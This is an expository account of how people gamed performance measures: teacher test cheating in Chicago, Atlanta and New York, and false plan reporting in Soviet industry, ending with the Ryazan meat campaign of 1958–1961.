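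Some honest classes will have wild scores or strange answers by chance, but they hardly ever have both, so Jacob and Levitt could use the combination to estimate how many classes cheated. In their working paper, 3.8% of classes with unremarkable answers had score movements extreme enough to fall in the city's top 5%. Among classes with unremarkable score movements, 2.6% had answers in the most suspicious 5%. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, about one class in 1,000 should be extreme on both (0.038 × 0.026). In Chicago, between 11 and 13 in 1,000 were, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

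Other cut-offs gave estimates from 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test. Many of these classes cheated on several tests. Between 3.4% and 5.6% of all classes cheated on at least one of the four tests in a given year. Jacob and Levitt put the minimum at 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year, or about 200.

They call their estimate a minimum because their method misses most moderate cheating. They tested the method by altering answers themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it detected the changes 4% of the time. The detection rate was just over half with six answers for half the class, and about 90% with nine answers for everybody. The estimate also leaves out a practice that seems to have been common, in which nearly every sheet in a class ends with a long run of the same letter. The test had no penalty for guessing, so a teacher could raise scores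 by filling in the blanks or telling pupils to do it. This is gaming too, but a teacher could defend it as advice on how to take a test.

The estimate could be too high if something other than cheating made large score swings and odd answers coincide in extreme cases. Jacob and Levitt sorted pupils into imaginary classes at random and found no cheating there, so their method doesn't produce false positives by chance alone. A real class might also give similar answers because its teacher had spent months on one skill, such as fractions. But Jacob and Levitt found that the answers on which suspected classes agreed most were no more likely to concern a single skill than in other classes.

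### The retest of 2002

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, let Jacob and Levitt choose classes to test again. The results are much better evidence than any of the statistical checks. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how trained staff from the central office gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the official one and guarded the answer sheets closely. Jacob and Levitt chose classes using that year's gains and answers, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. Some of the suspect classes had both large gains and suspicious answers. Others had suspicious answers but only ordinary gains, which might mean a poor teacher had cheated to hide how little the class had learned. For comparison they added classes with large gains and normal answers, and some classes chosen at random.

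The table shows gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

| Type of class | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
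| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, told The Chicago Reporter that pupils rarely do as well on a retest, which doesn't count, and that some get nervous or angry when officials arrive. That explains the small drop in the random classes, but not why classes with suspicious answers lost so much more than classes with equally large gains and normal answers. The teachers in the second group of suspects had apparently taught their pupils about half a normal year's work.

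Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* puts the total at 117 classes, of which 76 were under suspicion. In 29 classes, scores fell by more than a grade equivalent on average. The district investigated all 29, disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some. Punishment had been extremely rare before then. When Jacob and Levitt wrote their working paper, they knew of only two cases in which the city had disciplined a teacher for cheating.

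### The effect of probation

Before 1996, teachers and parents mostly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. Then Chicago put elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Maths scores did not count towards probation. The district could close schools that did not improve on probation and dismiss or reassign their staff. The city also ended social promotion, the custom of moving children up a grade whatever they had learned. From spring 1997, pupils in the third and sixth grades had to reach a minimum score in both reading and maths to move up.

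Averaged over all classes, cheating rose by 0.2 percentage points with probation and 0.1 points with the promotion rule, but neither rise was statistically significant. For a weak class, one standard deviation below the mean, the coefficients in the published table imply much larger rises of about 0.65 points from probation and 0.43 from the promotion rule. (The article's text swaps these two numbers, probably by mistake.) Since the method flags 1.1% of classes on an average test, the two policies together would roughly double that rate for a weak third-grade reading class. Jacob and Levitt found no significant change in classes one standard deviation above the mean, which were unlikely to be in schools at risk of probation.

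Jacob and Levitt conclude that cheating responds strongly to "relatively minor changes in incentives". The rise is large relative to the starting rate, though it amounts to cheating in about one more weak class in 100. They call the changes minor because the city closed no elementary school on probation in these years and the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay. That description is harder to accept, because a teacher in the spring of 1997 could not know that her school would survive, and the punishment may have looked severe to her. Teachers and administrators told Jacob and Levitt that probation was extremely undesirable, and by 2002 the district had reconstituted seven high schools. According to The Chicago Reporter, most new teachers were on contracts that let a principal dismiss them at will.

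Teachers who cheated seem to have known which pupils' scores mattered for probation. They were most likely to change answers for pupils between the 25th and 50th national percentiles, whom a few marks could lift over the norm that counted for probation. They were less likely to do so for pupils whose scores the district left out of its reports. They may also have shifted from favouring stronger pupils to favouring weaker ones after the reforms, though that shift is only marginally significant.

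Jacob and Levitt did not test whether cheating jumped among schools near 15%, where the threat of probation stops abruptly. Their equations assumed that the effect of each policy changed linearly with a class's past scores, so they could have found only a gradual change. Their method also misses most moderate cheating, so the records can't show whether individual teachers began cheating heavily all at once, as the fixed-cost model predicts, or increased it gradually. For example, the method would almost always have missed a teacher who began by correcting three answers for five pupils.

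Neither version of the study gives a rate for each year, but cheating began before the reforms. In the mid-1980s an official, Carol Perlman, retested 23 Chicago schools suspected of cheating, partly because of heavy erasures, and they did much worse than 17 comparison schools. On one fifth-grade test in 1993, when teachers had little reason to cheat, the study's method flagged 1.13% of classes, about the same as the average for the whole period.

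The Chicago Reporter's account of an early version of the research contains the only dated rise in cheating. The city announced its first probation list in September 1996, and cheating on the reading test rose by 75% the following spring. Nearly all the increase came from schools in the bottom third of the city. Cheating on the maths tests did not increase. Maths counted for promotion but not for probation, which suggests that probation caused the rise in reading. A new version of the test also came in that year, but it covered maths as well, and Jacob and Levitt found that new versions had no significant effect on cheating.

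This version of the study estimated that cheating occurred in about 2% of classrooms, and the published article does not repeat the 75% figure. This version also found that the promotion rule made almost no difference, whereas the article reports a clear effect in weak classes, so the evidence about promotion is less certain. If the 1997 figure is roughly right, gaming rose sharply from an existing low level within a school year of the threat. Without data from later years, it is unclear whether it then levelled off or kept rising.

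Teachers also cheated less where cheating was harder. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where pupils sat two different tests. Third-grade teachers could test their own pupils, while others had to swap classes, and teachers who tested their own class were about 50% more likely to cheat. The stakes did not obviously differ in these cases, so they are some of the best evidence that the ease of cheating matters as well as the reward.

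### Repetition and copying

A class that had cheated on exactly one of the other three subjects that year was about ten times as likely to cheat on the fourth as a class that had cheated on none, and a class that had cheated on all three was more than 50 times as likely. If there was cheating in a classroom one year, the chance of cheating on the same subject there the next year was nearly ten percentage points higher. These patterns would appear if cheating became easier after the first time, but also if a few teachers were simply dishonest. The records can't be used to separate the two explanations because they identify classrooms rather than teachers.

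Cheating clustered much less within schools than within classes. Based on the published table, if the share of other classes cheating on a test rises by ten percentage points, a class's own chance of cheating on it rises by about 1.7 points. In the copying model, a group tips from nobody gaming to everybody gaming only if each additional ten points of gaming brings in more than another ten. Even if copying explained the whole association in Chicago, ten classes that cheated independently would lead only about two others to cheat. Pressures that the classes shared probably explain some of the association, but the method also misses many cheats, which weakens any association it can measure.

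One teacher who spoke to The Chicago Reporter had heard of colleagues agreeing to cheat for each other's classes. Another said that the aides who supervised the test at her school joked about the cheating but did not report it, because "you don't snitch". Levitt and Jacob, however, told the magazine that where they found cheating, it was usually in a single classroom.

Cheating had very little effect on Chicago's overall results. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that reading and maths scores rose sharply after the reforms. To estimate how much of such a rise new cheating could explain, Jacob and Levitt assumed in their working paper that the policies had caused another 0.5 to 1% of classes to cheat on a given test, and that each gained two grade equivalents, a larger gain than they ever observed. The city's average reading score would have risen by 0.01 to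 0.02 of a grade equivalent, about two to four days of schooling. Even if they had missed four new cheating classes for each one they caught, the rise would be no more than 0.1, about a month. The early version attributed no more than a tenth of the gains between 1993 and 1999 to cheating.

So cheating did not cause proxy collapse across the city as a whole, and any large inflation in its scores must have come from legal methods such as coaching. But cheating did distort the scores of individual classes. In the first group of suspects in 2002, more than half of the year's apparent progress in reading disappeared within a month. A parent or headteacher looking at the official scores would have thought those teachers were among the best in the city.

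### Atlanta

In July 2011 the Office of Governor Nathan Deal published the findings of a state investigation into Atlanta's results on the 2009 Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, Georgia's annual school test. The investigators examined 56 schools and found cheating in 44 of them. They concluded that 178 teachers and principals had cheated, and 82 of them confessed. The investigators conducted more than 2,100 interviews, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011).

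They also relied on the state's analysis of erasures, which they checked and judged to be sound. Pupils who change their own answers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but somebody correcting the sheets afterwards nearly always changes wrong to right. Jacob and Levitt describe a well-known case from 1996 in which a prize-winning elementary school in Connecticut had up to five times as many erasures as other schools in its district, and 89% of those erasures changed a wrong answer to a right one.

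Atlanta's 44 schools out of 56 cannot be compared directly with the 4–5% of classes in Chicago, because one figure counts schools and the other counts classes. If each of 20 classes in a school had a 5% chance of cheating, independently of the others, 64% of such schools would contain at least one cheating class. The investigators also probably did not examine a random selection of schools. The number of educators involved is a better guide. It averages about four for each school where the investigators found cheating, and this is a minimum because it includes only people they could identify.

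Atlanta differed most clearly from Chicago in the part that principals played. The investigators held 38 of the 56 principals responsible, either because they took part in the cheating or because they should have known about it. They also found that the superintendent, Beverly Hall, and her senior staff "knew, or should have known", according to the extracts in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Administrators had denied the cheating for years. One teacher, who said she had cheated because she feared retaliation, told the investigators that the school system "is run like the mob".

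The fixed-cost model leaves out this kind of fear because it assumes that teachers lose nothing by staying honest. When the people who should punish cheating want high scores instead, honest teachers are penalized, and the net penalty for cheating may fall to zero or below. Cheating can then spread from one teacher to many in a school without any change in the official rewards. In Chicago, either imitation among teachers did not have this effect or Jacob and Levitt's method did not detect it.

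Cheating in Atlanta went on for about a decade before the state's findings appeared. Samuels (2011), in *Investigators Offer a Look Inside Atlanta's Cheating Scandal*, notes that although the inquiry centred on 2009, confessions went back to as early as 2001, and the investigators found "organized and systemic misconduct" from that year. Some of the cheating predates the federal accountability law of 2002. The confessions show that cheating had begun by 2001, but not how many schools were involved. It could have spread to a few more classrooms each year, or reached most of the guilty schools early and stayed there.

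The delay harmed pupils. The investigators said that thousands of children had missed remedial teaching because their inflated scores hid their need for it.

### Marking up near misses in New York

In New York, teachers altered marks while marking the Regents Examinations, the state's high-school exit exams. For years, each school's own teachers marked these exams. A pupil who fell one or two marks short of a cut-off could lose a diploma, and the teacher adding up the marks might well know her.

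Researchers can detect this kind of gaming from the scores alone by looking for bunching, an excess of scores just above a pass line matched by a gap just below it. Suppose the pass line is 50 and honest marking would put 1,000 pupils on each total from 46 to 53. If teachers add two marks for 40% of the pupils on 48 and on 49, those totals drop to 600 pupils each, while 50 and 51 rise to 1,400 each.

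| Total mark | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest marking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported marks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A researcher sees only the bottom row. She assumes that, without gaming, the number of pupils would change smoothly from one total to the next, and she estimates the missing row from the totals well away from the pass line. She finds 800 fewer pupils below the line than the 2,000 she expected, so teachers raised 40% of the near misses. She can't tell which of the 1,400 pupils on 50 earned their mark. She also wouldn't notice if teachers raised everyone's marks equally, because that would shift the whole distribution without changing its shape.

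Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Regents exams in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019). They found systematic manipulation just below the cut-offs, and blamed the design of the exams and schools' scoring of their own exams. In the 2016 working-paper version, they estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs, coincidentally the same proportion as in the invented example.

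That is a far higher rate than Jacob, who also worked on this study, found with Levitt in Chicago. It covers only papers close to a pass line, where one or two marks matter most, not all papers or all teachers. Raising a mark in New York was also much easier than changing an answer in Chicago. A Chicago teacher had to rub out a child's answer and write in another, and could hardly deny what she had done. A New York teacher could look again at a borderline answer and give it the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. The Fordham Institute's summary of the research quotes the suggestion that the practice may have been a "cultural norm" in New York's high schools. If so, new teachers learned it as part of the job and could start with almost no difficulty.

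Some of the teachers may have meant to help their pupils, and the results were mixed. Dee and colleagues estimate that inflating a pupil's score made her about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate and about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. They think it helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, and harmed stronger ones, who passed without learning the introductory material well.

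New York ended the practice by centralising marking. Fordham reports that all of the tampering appeared to stop soon afterwards, and Dee and colleagues also credit a series of reforms with eliminating it. The disappearance of the bunching supports their explanation, because a harmless quirk in the scoring would have survived a change of markers. It also shows that a practice affecting two in five near misses could end quickly once teachers lost the opportunity, even though pupils still had to reach a pass mark.

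## Output plans and false reports in Soviet industry

A Soviet factory director had to meet an output plan every month. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, decided the country's priorities, planners turned them into quotas, and ministries divided the quotas among their factories. If a factory fell even one percentage point short of its plan, the director lost a bonus worth 20–50% of his basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. The American economist Joseph Berliner published these figures in 1957, and Harrison (2010) cites them in *Forging Success*, a study of managers who hid such failures.

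The rest of the management team shared in the bonus, and a director who kept missing the plan could expect reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to his career. Ordinary workers also felt some of the pressure. *Factory Entrance* describes a photograph of a noticeboard at a factory gate. The wire shop had fulfilled 101% of its plan for the first ten days of December. The rolling shop had fulfilled only 71% and received a crab as a shameful prize.

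Soviet industry was meant to produce goods that other factories and households could use. Planners measured most industrial output by its value in rubles, at fixed prices that could be decades old. From 1928 to 1950, according to *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, they used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". They set quotas for food and timber by weight or volume.

In *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, Grossman (1960) considered it perhaps the greatest defect of Soviet statistics that people helped to produce the figures by which they were rewarded. Checks and strict penalties limited the damage. But factories had to report their output within a few days, and Grossman thought the haste and the volume of paperwork gave skilled distorters an opportunity. He also suggested that statistical offices liked to judge the reporting system by how promptly reports arrived, because promptness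 was much easier to check than accuracy.

### Nails, tanks and unfinished flats

Directors could often protect their bonuses without lying, by making whatever counted most towards the plan. Steel mills with plans in tons made their sheet too thick, because thin sheet made the plan harder to fulfil. Lorry depots sent vehicles on useless journeys to increase their ton-kilometres. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about heavy chandeliers, which factories made because their plans were in tons, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way to fulfil a furniture plan in rubles.

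The most famous story of this kind is about a nail factory that made vast numbers of tiny nails when planners counted its output, and a few gigantic ones when they weighed it. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently published in 1954, in which a crane holds up a single enormous nail. When someone asks who needs it, the manager replies that this doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its nail plan at a stroke. In 1957 *Newsweek* printed a tamer version as fact, about a factory in Kuibyshev that made only small nails until its quota changed to weight, and then only large ones. The report may be true, but *Newsweek* could also have been repeating a joke, and no factory record of it seems to have been found.

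Another response was "storming", a rush at the end of the month or year to finish whatever the plan required. Builders in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, completed more than half of their 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. Some of that was hurried work and some was fraud. In the last days of 1960 the city's leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water supplies or heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs to the housing supposedly finished in 1958 had cost 16 million rubles. The city executive had shared a million-ruble bonus for 1959.

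A factory could also count output from the next month. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, which it completed on 15 September. That left too little time for the September plan, and 44% of it was still outstanding on the last day of the month. The provincial party secretary knew this and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% for September. It reached that total on 15 October, and until then it had officially produced nothing for October. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew they hadn't earned it, began to complain.

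Managers who borrowed from future output did eventually produce the goods. The more serious offence was *pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on", in which managers reported output that did not exist. One transport depot reported journeys that its drivers never made. State plans had the force of law, so a manager who falsely reported fulfilling one was deceiving the state and could go to prison.

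### The ratchet effect

Under the ratchet effect, a director who did well one year faced a higher target the next. Suppose a factory can make 110 tractors a year and its first target is 100. The director earns a bonus of 30% of his salary for reaching the target, plus 1% for each tractor above it. Planners set each new target three tractors above the last reported output. The table compares a director who makes as many tractors as he can with one who makes only as many as the plan requires.

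| Year | Full effort: target | Full effort: output | Full effort: bonus | Holding back: target | Holding back: output | Holding back: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 40% | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 30% |
| 3 | 113 | 110 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 30% |

Over three years the first director makes 330 tractors and earns bonuses worth 40% of a year's salary. The second makes 309 and earns bonuses worth 90%. Holding back leaves the country with 21 fewer tractors, but it is not gaming, since it lowers the measure.

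The first director could lie in the second year, reporting 113 tractors when the factory made 110, and keep his 30%. If the planners believe him and set the next target at 116, he has to overstate output by six tractors in the third year and nine in the fourth. A small lie therefore tends to grow under a ratchet, unless the factory becomes more productive or the planners relent. The cautious director only postpones the problem, because his target reaches 112 in the fifth year, which is more than the factory can make.

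The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1980 that managers who expect a ratchet do best to limit their output to the plan. Harrison found something similar among managers who lied. In the 16 cases where he knew what they had claimed, nobody reported less than 100% of the plan and the median claim was 100.9%, even though exceeding it brought generous rewards. This is weaker evidence for the ratchet than it looks, because a manager who has missed the plan has to invent every unit he reports above it, and the risk of exposure might make him stop at 100% even if next year's target were fixed.

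### Trials and party investigations

Until the Soviet archives opened, Western knowledge of false reporting came from émigrés and a censored press. Harrison used two sets of archival records. The first dates from a campaign against false reporting (*pripiski*). On 16 July 1946 the government issued a secret decree that called false plan reports a "criminal, anti-state practice" and blamed prosecutors and courts for being lenient. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted up to the end of January 1947 and sent most of them to prison. Four received death sentences. Officials in the republics sent summaries of 59 of these trials to Moscow.

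The other set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party. The commission's files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 complaints of plan fraud, and investigators upheld 88 of them.

| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Most people accused in one case | 12 | 76 |
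| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Median loss to the state, rubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average loss to the state, rubles | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |

A typical monthly wage was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961, so even the median fraud was far too large to be rounding up. These averages rest on few cases, since only ten trial summaries and 29 party files give the fraud as a share of the plan. The cases are also not a random sample, because Russia, which held most of the trials, summarised only a quarter of them, and officials probably chose the more striking ones. In the late 1950s, the commission received over 10,000 petitions a year about every kind of abuse and investigated about 1,000.

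The campaign was small by Stalin's standards. Prosecutors in the Russian republic took at most about 40 cases a month to court, whereas Soviet courts sentenced more than 300,000 people to six years or more for theft in 1948. By June 1947 the Russian justice minister was asking to stop his monthly reports, because there were few new cases and none involved offences committed since the decree. Fear may have made managers more honest, or prosecutors may have lost interest. If fear was the reason, it soon wore off, because the commission's files show frauds rising again between 1947 and 1952.

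Harrison also found that, after allowing for the size of the fraud, each additional member of a conspiracy added roughly three to five months to the average sentence at trial and about a year to the ringleader's. Defendants far from Moscow or outside the Russian republic tended to get longer sentences, although he could not establish which mattered more. The fifth of the population living nearest to Moscow accounted for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials.

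The party was much more lenient than the courts. Its investigators dealt with bigger frauds, yet four cases in five ended in a reprimand, a transfer or something milder. They considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the value of the fraud, the number of people involved or the method.

He attributes this leniency partly to a shortage of capable managers, whom the party did not want to waste. Local party leaders also needed to report success, so they were often accomplices, as in Chelyabinsk. If a director had lied because the plan was impossible, punishing him would have drawn attention to the planners' mistake. A Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 said that the "gunfire" against *pripiski* weakened as the target became more important.

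### Why a large lie needed a partner

Soviet factories usually had customers waiting for their output, whereas nobody needs a pupil's test score the following week. If a factory reported 100 tonnes of steel and delivered 75, its customer knew at once that the report was false and had good reason to complain, because it had its own plan to meet. The customer could usually cover a shortfall of 1 or 2% as a favour, since most factories hid spare materials.

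The bonus rule also encouraged small lies. A director who invented 1% of his output saved the same bonus as one who invented 25%, at much less risk. Émigrés told Berliner that managers frequently "prolonged" a month by counting output from the next, but rarely dared to invent figures. Former statistical staff told the British researchers Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson that *pripiski* were widespread but generally not large. Others told the economist Susan Linz that nobody complained about small errors.

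Managers who wanted to lie on a larger scale needed the customer's cooperation. In borrowing, customers cooperated out of goodwill because they expected to receive the goods eventually. Harrison's other main type of collusion, which he calls a joint venture, let both sides fulfil their plans with goods that never changed hands. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine faced a potato shortage. The state buying office gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes and paid them 340 rubles a tonne, and the farms promised to deliver in the spring. If they defaulted, they would buy the potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles.

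By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles for produce they had sold for 680,000. They lost 720,000 rubles but could show that they had met their plan, and the buying office could show that it had bought 2,000 tonnes and sold them at the planned margin. The industrial towns that should have received the potatoes went without. Elsewhere, farms bought butter from city shops and resold it to the state as new produce.

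Such schemes needed many participants, each of whom was a potential informer. The average joint venture in the party files involved more than 12 people, compared with five or fewer for every other method. Harrison reasons that a conspiracy had an ideal size, since a small one lacked some of the people needed to support the story and a large one was likely to leak. If so, few of the conspiracies that the authorities caught should be middle-sized. Of the 59 trials, he counts 37 with one or two defendants, six with three to five and five with more.

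Harrison's argument about size is plausible, but the numbers do not support it well. The three groups add up to 48 trials, so at least one count must be wrong. In the party files the gap nearly disappears, with 39 cases involving one or two people and 34 involving three to five. His statistical test rejects a bell-shaped curve for the logarithm of the number accused, but whole numbers that cluster at one and two would fit such a curve badly anyway. Harrison published his coded data in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so other researchers can check the counts.

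Nobody knows how many minor frauds there were. Harrison guesses by analogy with scientists, of whom about 2% admit to inventing data and 34% to lesser malpractice. Suppose that minor frauds were likewise 17 times as common as major ones in Soviet industry, that 95 of every 100 known frauds were major, and that the authorities found a third of the major ones. For every 100 known frauds, there would then have been 285 major frauds and about 4,850 minor ones, and the authorities would have exposed only about one minor fraud in 1,000. Soviet managers may not have resembled scientists, and the one-third detection rate is an assumption, but the scarcity of minor cases in the files is hard to explain unless the authorities ignored them.

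The evidence that large frauds were rare is weaker. It comes mainly from émigrés, most of whom had held junior posts and often knew of events only at second hand. The 88 proven cases in 20 years are few for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, but the commission passed most complaints back to local officials, some of whom were involved in false reporting. Large frauds were probably less common than small ones, but how much less common is unknown.

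Unlike the actors in the fixed-cost model, Soviet managers seem to have been barely reluctant to tell a small lie and very reluctant to tell a large one. Harrison cites experiments by Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who found that most people are comfortable bending the truth a little but feel real discomfort once they cross some threshold. Managers like this would file slightly false reports for almost any bonus, but would stay below the threshold until something made larger lies seem safe too.

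### The law of equal cheating

Western economists had to estimate Soviet growth from official figures that they knew to be inflated. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that false reports did not necessarily exaggerate the growth rate, because he saw no reason to think that managers falsified "more in one year than in another". If output rises from 100 to 106 and managers overstate it by 5% in both years, reported output rises from 105 to 111.3, which is still 6% growth. If they overstate it by 5% in the first year and 8% in the second, reported growth is 9%.

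This became known as the law of equal cheating, though nobody had tested it. Grossman complained that the law occupied an "unmerited throne". He and Shenfield suspected that cheating rose as plans became tauter, meaning that their targets were closer to the most that factories could produce, or further beyond it.

The cases in the party files rise to three peaks, in the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and fall to zero or nearly so after each. Harrison thinks these were real waves of fraud, rather than periods when investigators were simply looking harder. A crackdown should bring in many trivial cases and so reduce the average size of the frauds, but in these files the average grew by more than 10% for each additional case in a year. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about false reports in agriculture, so the highest peak came when it was paying little attention.

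Harrison's evidence is good enough to reject equal cheating for large frauds, at least as a rule that holds every year. It is not conclusive, because the files contain fewer than five cases a year on average and nobody knows how officials chose them. Officials may have been more willing to send Moscow a case when it was large and similar cases were already causing trouble, which would also make the number of cases and their value rise together.

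Harrison's data don't show whether petty cheating was steady, because hardly any of it reached the files. He thinks it was endemic and persistent, in which case Nove may have been roughly right about most false reports. Harrison also thinks fraud did little to bias long-run growth figures. Borrowed output cancels out over time, as the tank factory's did when its August surplus became an October deficit, and investigators were supposed to have larger frauds removed from the record. Figures for single years are less reliable, particularly around 1960.

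Harrison's data cannot show whether taut plans caused the waves of false reporting, because he has no measure of how demanding each year's plan was. He expects a higher quota to increase both output and false reporting, but he found no economic conditions that obviously triggered the waves. Growth became steadier in the 1950s, and he suggests that this made planners more trusting and managers less afraid that a bad year would expose them. Managers also watched one another and copied what seemed to work.

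The evidence on the last wave supports Grossman and Shenfield more than Harrison allows. That wave came after Khrushchev promised in 1957 to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and while he was demanding a huge increase in meat production. Targets in housing and farming can become impossible to meet even when the economy as a whole is calm, and national growth figures would not show this. But Harrison and Kim (2001), in *Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy*, associate the looser plans of the 1970s with a spread of disloyal behaviour. In their model, managers who obtained resources corruptly could use them to produce more and report more honestly, which gave planners a reason to keep plans taut and tolerate the corruption.

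Better evidence that larger rewards go with more fraud comes from capitalist firms. Harrison cites a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Among firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 6.6% had experienced accounting fraud. The figure was 10.5% where such pay made up no more than half of the total and 15.5% where it made up more than half. Fraud therefore appears to increase gradually with performance-related pay across firms, though not necessarily within each one, and firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways.

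Soviet managers' methods changed too. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowing. Simpler frauds and the first joint ventures appeared alongside it between 1947 and 1952, and by 1957–61 joint ventures had displaced the other methods. The change partly reflects a shift in the files from factories to farms, where nearly all the joint ventures took place. But these schemes also spread because a district that had met an impossible quota set an example to its neighbours. In the last wave, they spread most disastrously in the meat campaign that began in Ryazan province.

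## The Ryazan meat campaign, 1958–1961

In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Soviet farms would have to raise their yearly deliveries from about 8 million tons to more than 20 million. He chose Ryazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow with about 1.5 million people, to lead the way. Aleksei Larionov had been its party chief since 1948, and according to official figures its milk yields had tripled in five years.

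On 30 December a party conference in Ryazan pledged 75,000 tons of meat for 1959, one and a half times the state plan, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), which draws on the party archives, reports that three days after the call one of Khrushchev's most trusted officials arrived with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000 tons. Larionov announced the new figure on 3 January 1959, although the province had no more cattle than before. Six days later it was on the front page of *Pravda*.

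### What Ryazan delivered

| Year | Pledged, tons | Reported, tons | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | no figure | 48,400 | not investigated |
| 1959 | 75,000, then 150,000 | 150,000 | about 60,000 from Ryazan's farms and 40,000 bought in |
| 1960 | 200,000 | pledge never declared fulfilled | roughly 61,000–66,000 by the end of November |

*Тульское «рязанское дело»* (Kometchikov, 2022), a study of the neighbouring province of Tula, summarises the findings of the party commission that investigated Ryazan's 1959 figure. Ryazan handed over 100,600 tons, of which its collective and state farms had produced about 60,000. It bought the rest from households in the province and from sellers outside it. The reported figure also included 31,200 tons of cattle that had supposedly stayed on the farms to be fattened and 16,800 tons that existed only on paper. Because the household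 meat came from Ryazan, 60,000 tons may understate what the province supplied. But the head of its executive committee admitted in May 1960 that such purchases added nothing to the country's food.

The 1960 figures come from Aristov (1961), *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова на пленуме*, a speech to the Ryazan party committee. Averky Aristov was the senior party official in charge of the Russian republic and had protected Larionov for years. He put deliveries for 1959 and the first 11 months of 1960 at 168,000 tons, and a moment later at 163,000, against 350,000 pledged. He attributed 102,000 tons to 1959, which leaves between 61,000 and 66,000 for the 11 months of 1960. Some of that had to go towards the 1959 shortfall.

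### Why the methods could not last

Ryazan's agents bought cattle and meat in neighbouring provinces, and even in Moscow's markets and shops. They paid 237 million rubles for 39,500 tons, or about 6,000 rubles a ton. This was legal, and the purchases went through the ordinary accounts. But the state had already bought the shop meat once, so when Ryazan sold it back, the national figures counted it twice.

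Buying meat from other provinces to meet a pledge works only while few provinces do it. Suppose ten provinces each produce 50,000 tons, and one of them pledges 100,000. It can buy about 5,600 tons from each of the other nine, leaving each with 11% less. If all ten pledge 100,000 tons, they need a million tons but have only half a million, however often they sell it to one another. Harrison compares such arrangements to Ponzi schemes, in which the organisers keep up appearances by paying insiders at the expense of outsiders until the money runs out.

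The second method was to count future deliveries as past ones. In August 1959 the government of the Russian republic allowed farms to weigh thin cattle, count the weight towards that year's plan and keep the animals for fattening. Any weight the animals gained would count towards the next year. Ryazan's limit was originally 10,000 tons, but Ryazan claimed 31,200. Officials sometimes counted the same weight in both years and sometimes invented the cattle. Larionov's agriculture secretary, V. P. Zenin, later claimed that Khrushchev had approved the larger figure, but Aristov spoke as if Moscow had allowed only 10,000.

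If farms produce x tons a year against a target of T and cover the gap each year by counting some of next year's cattle, they owe n(T − x) tons after n years. The debt reaches a full year's output after x/(T − x) years, and after that even delivering everything they produce in a year would not clear it. A province that produces 60,000 tons a year and reports 66,000 reaches this point after ten years, by which time its managers may have moved on. One that produces 60,000 and reports 150,000 would owe 90,000 tons, or a year and a half of output, after one year.

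Ryazan covered only about a third of its gap in this way, but 31,200 tons was still half a year's real output. It entered 1960 owing that amount, with a target of 200,000 tons. Early that summer, while on holiday in Karlovy Vary, Larionov wrote to Zenin that he was deeply troubled about the 20,000 tons they still owed.

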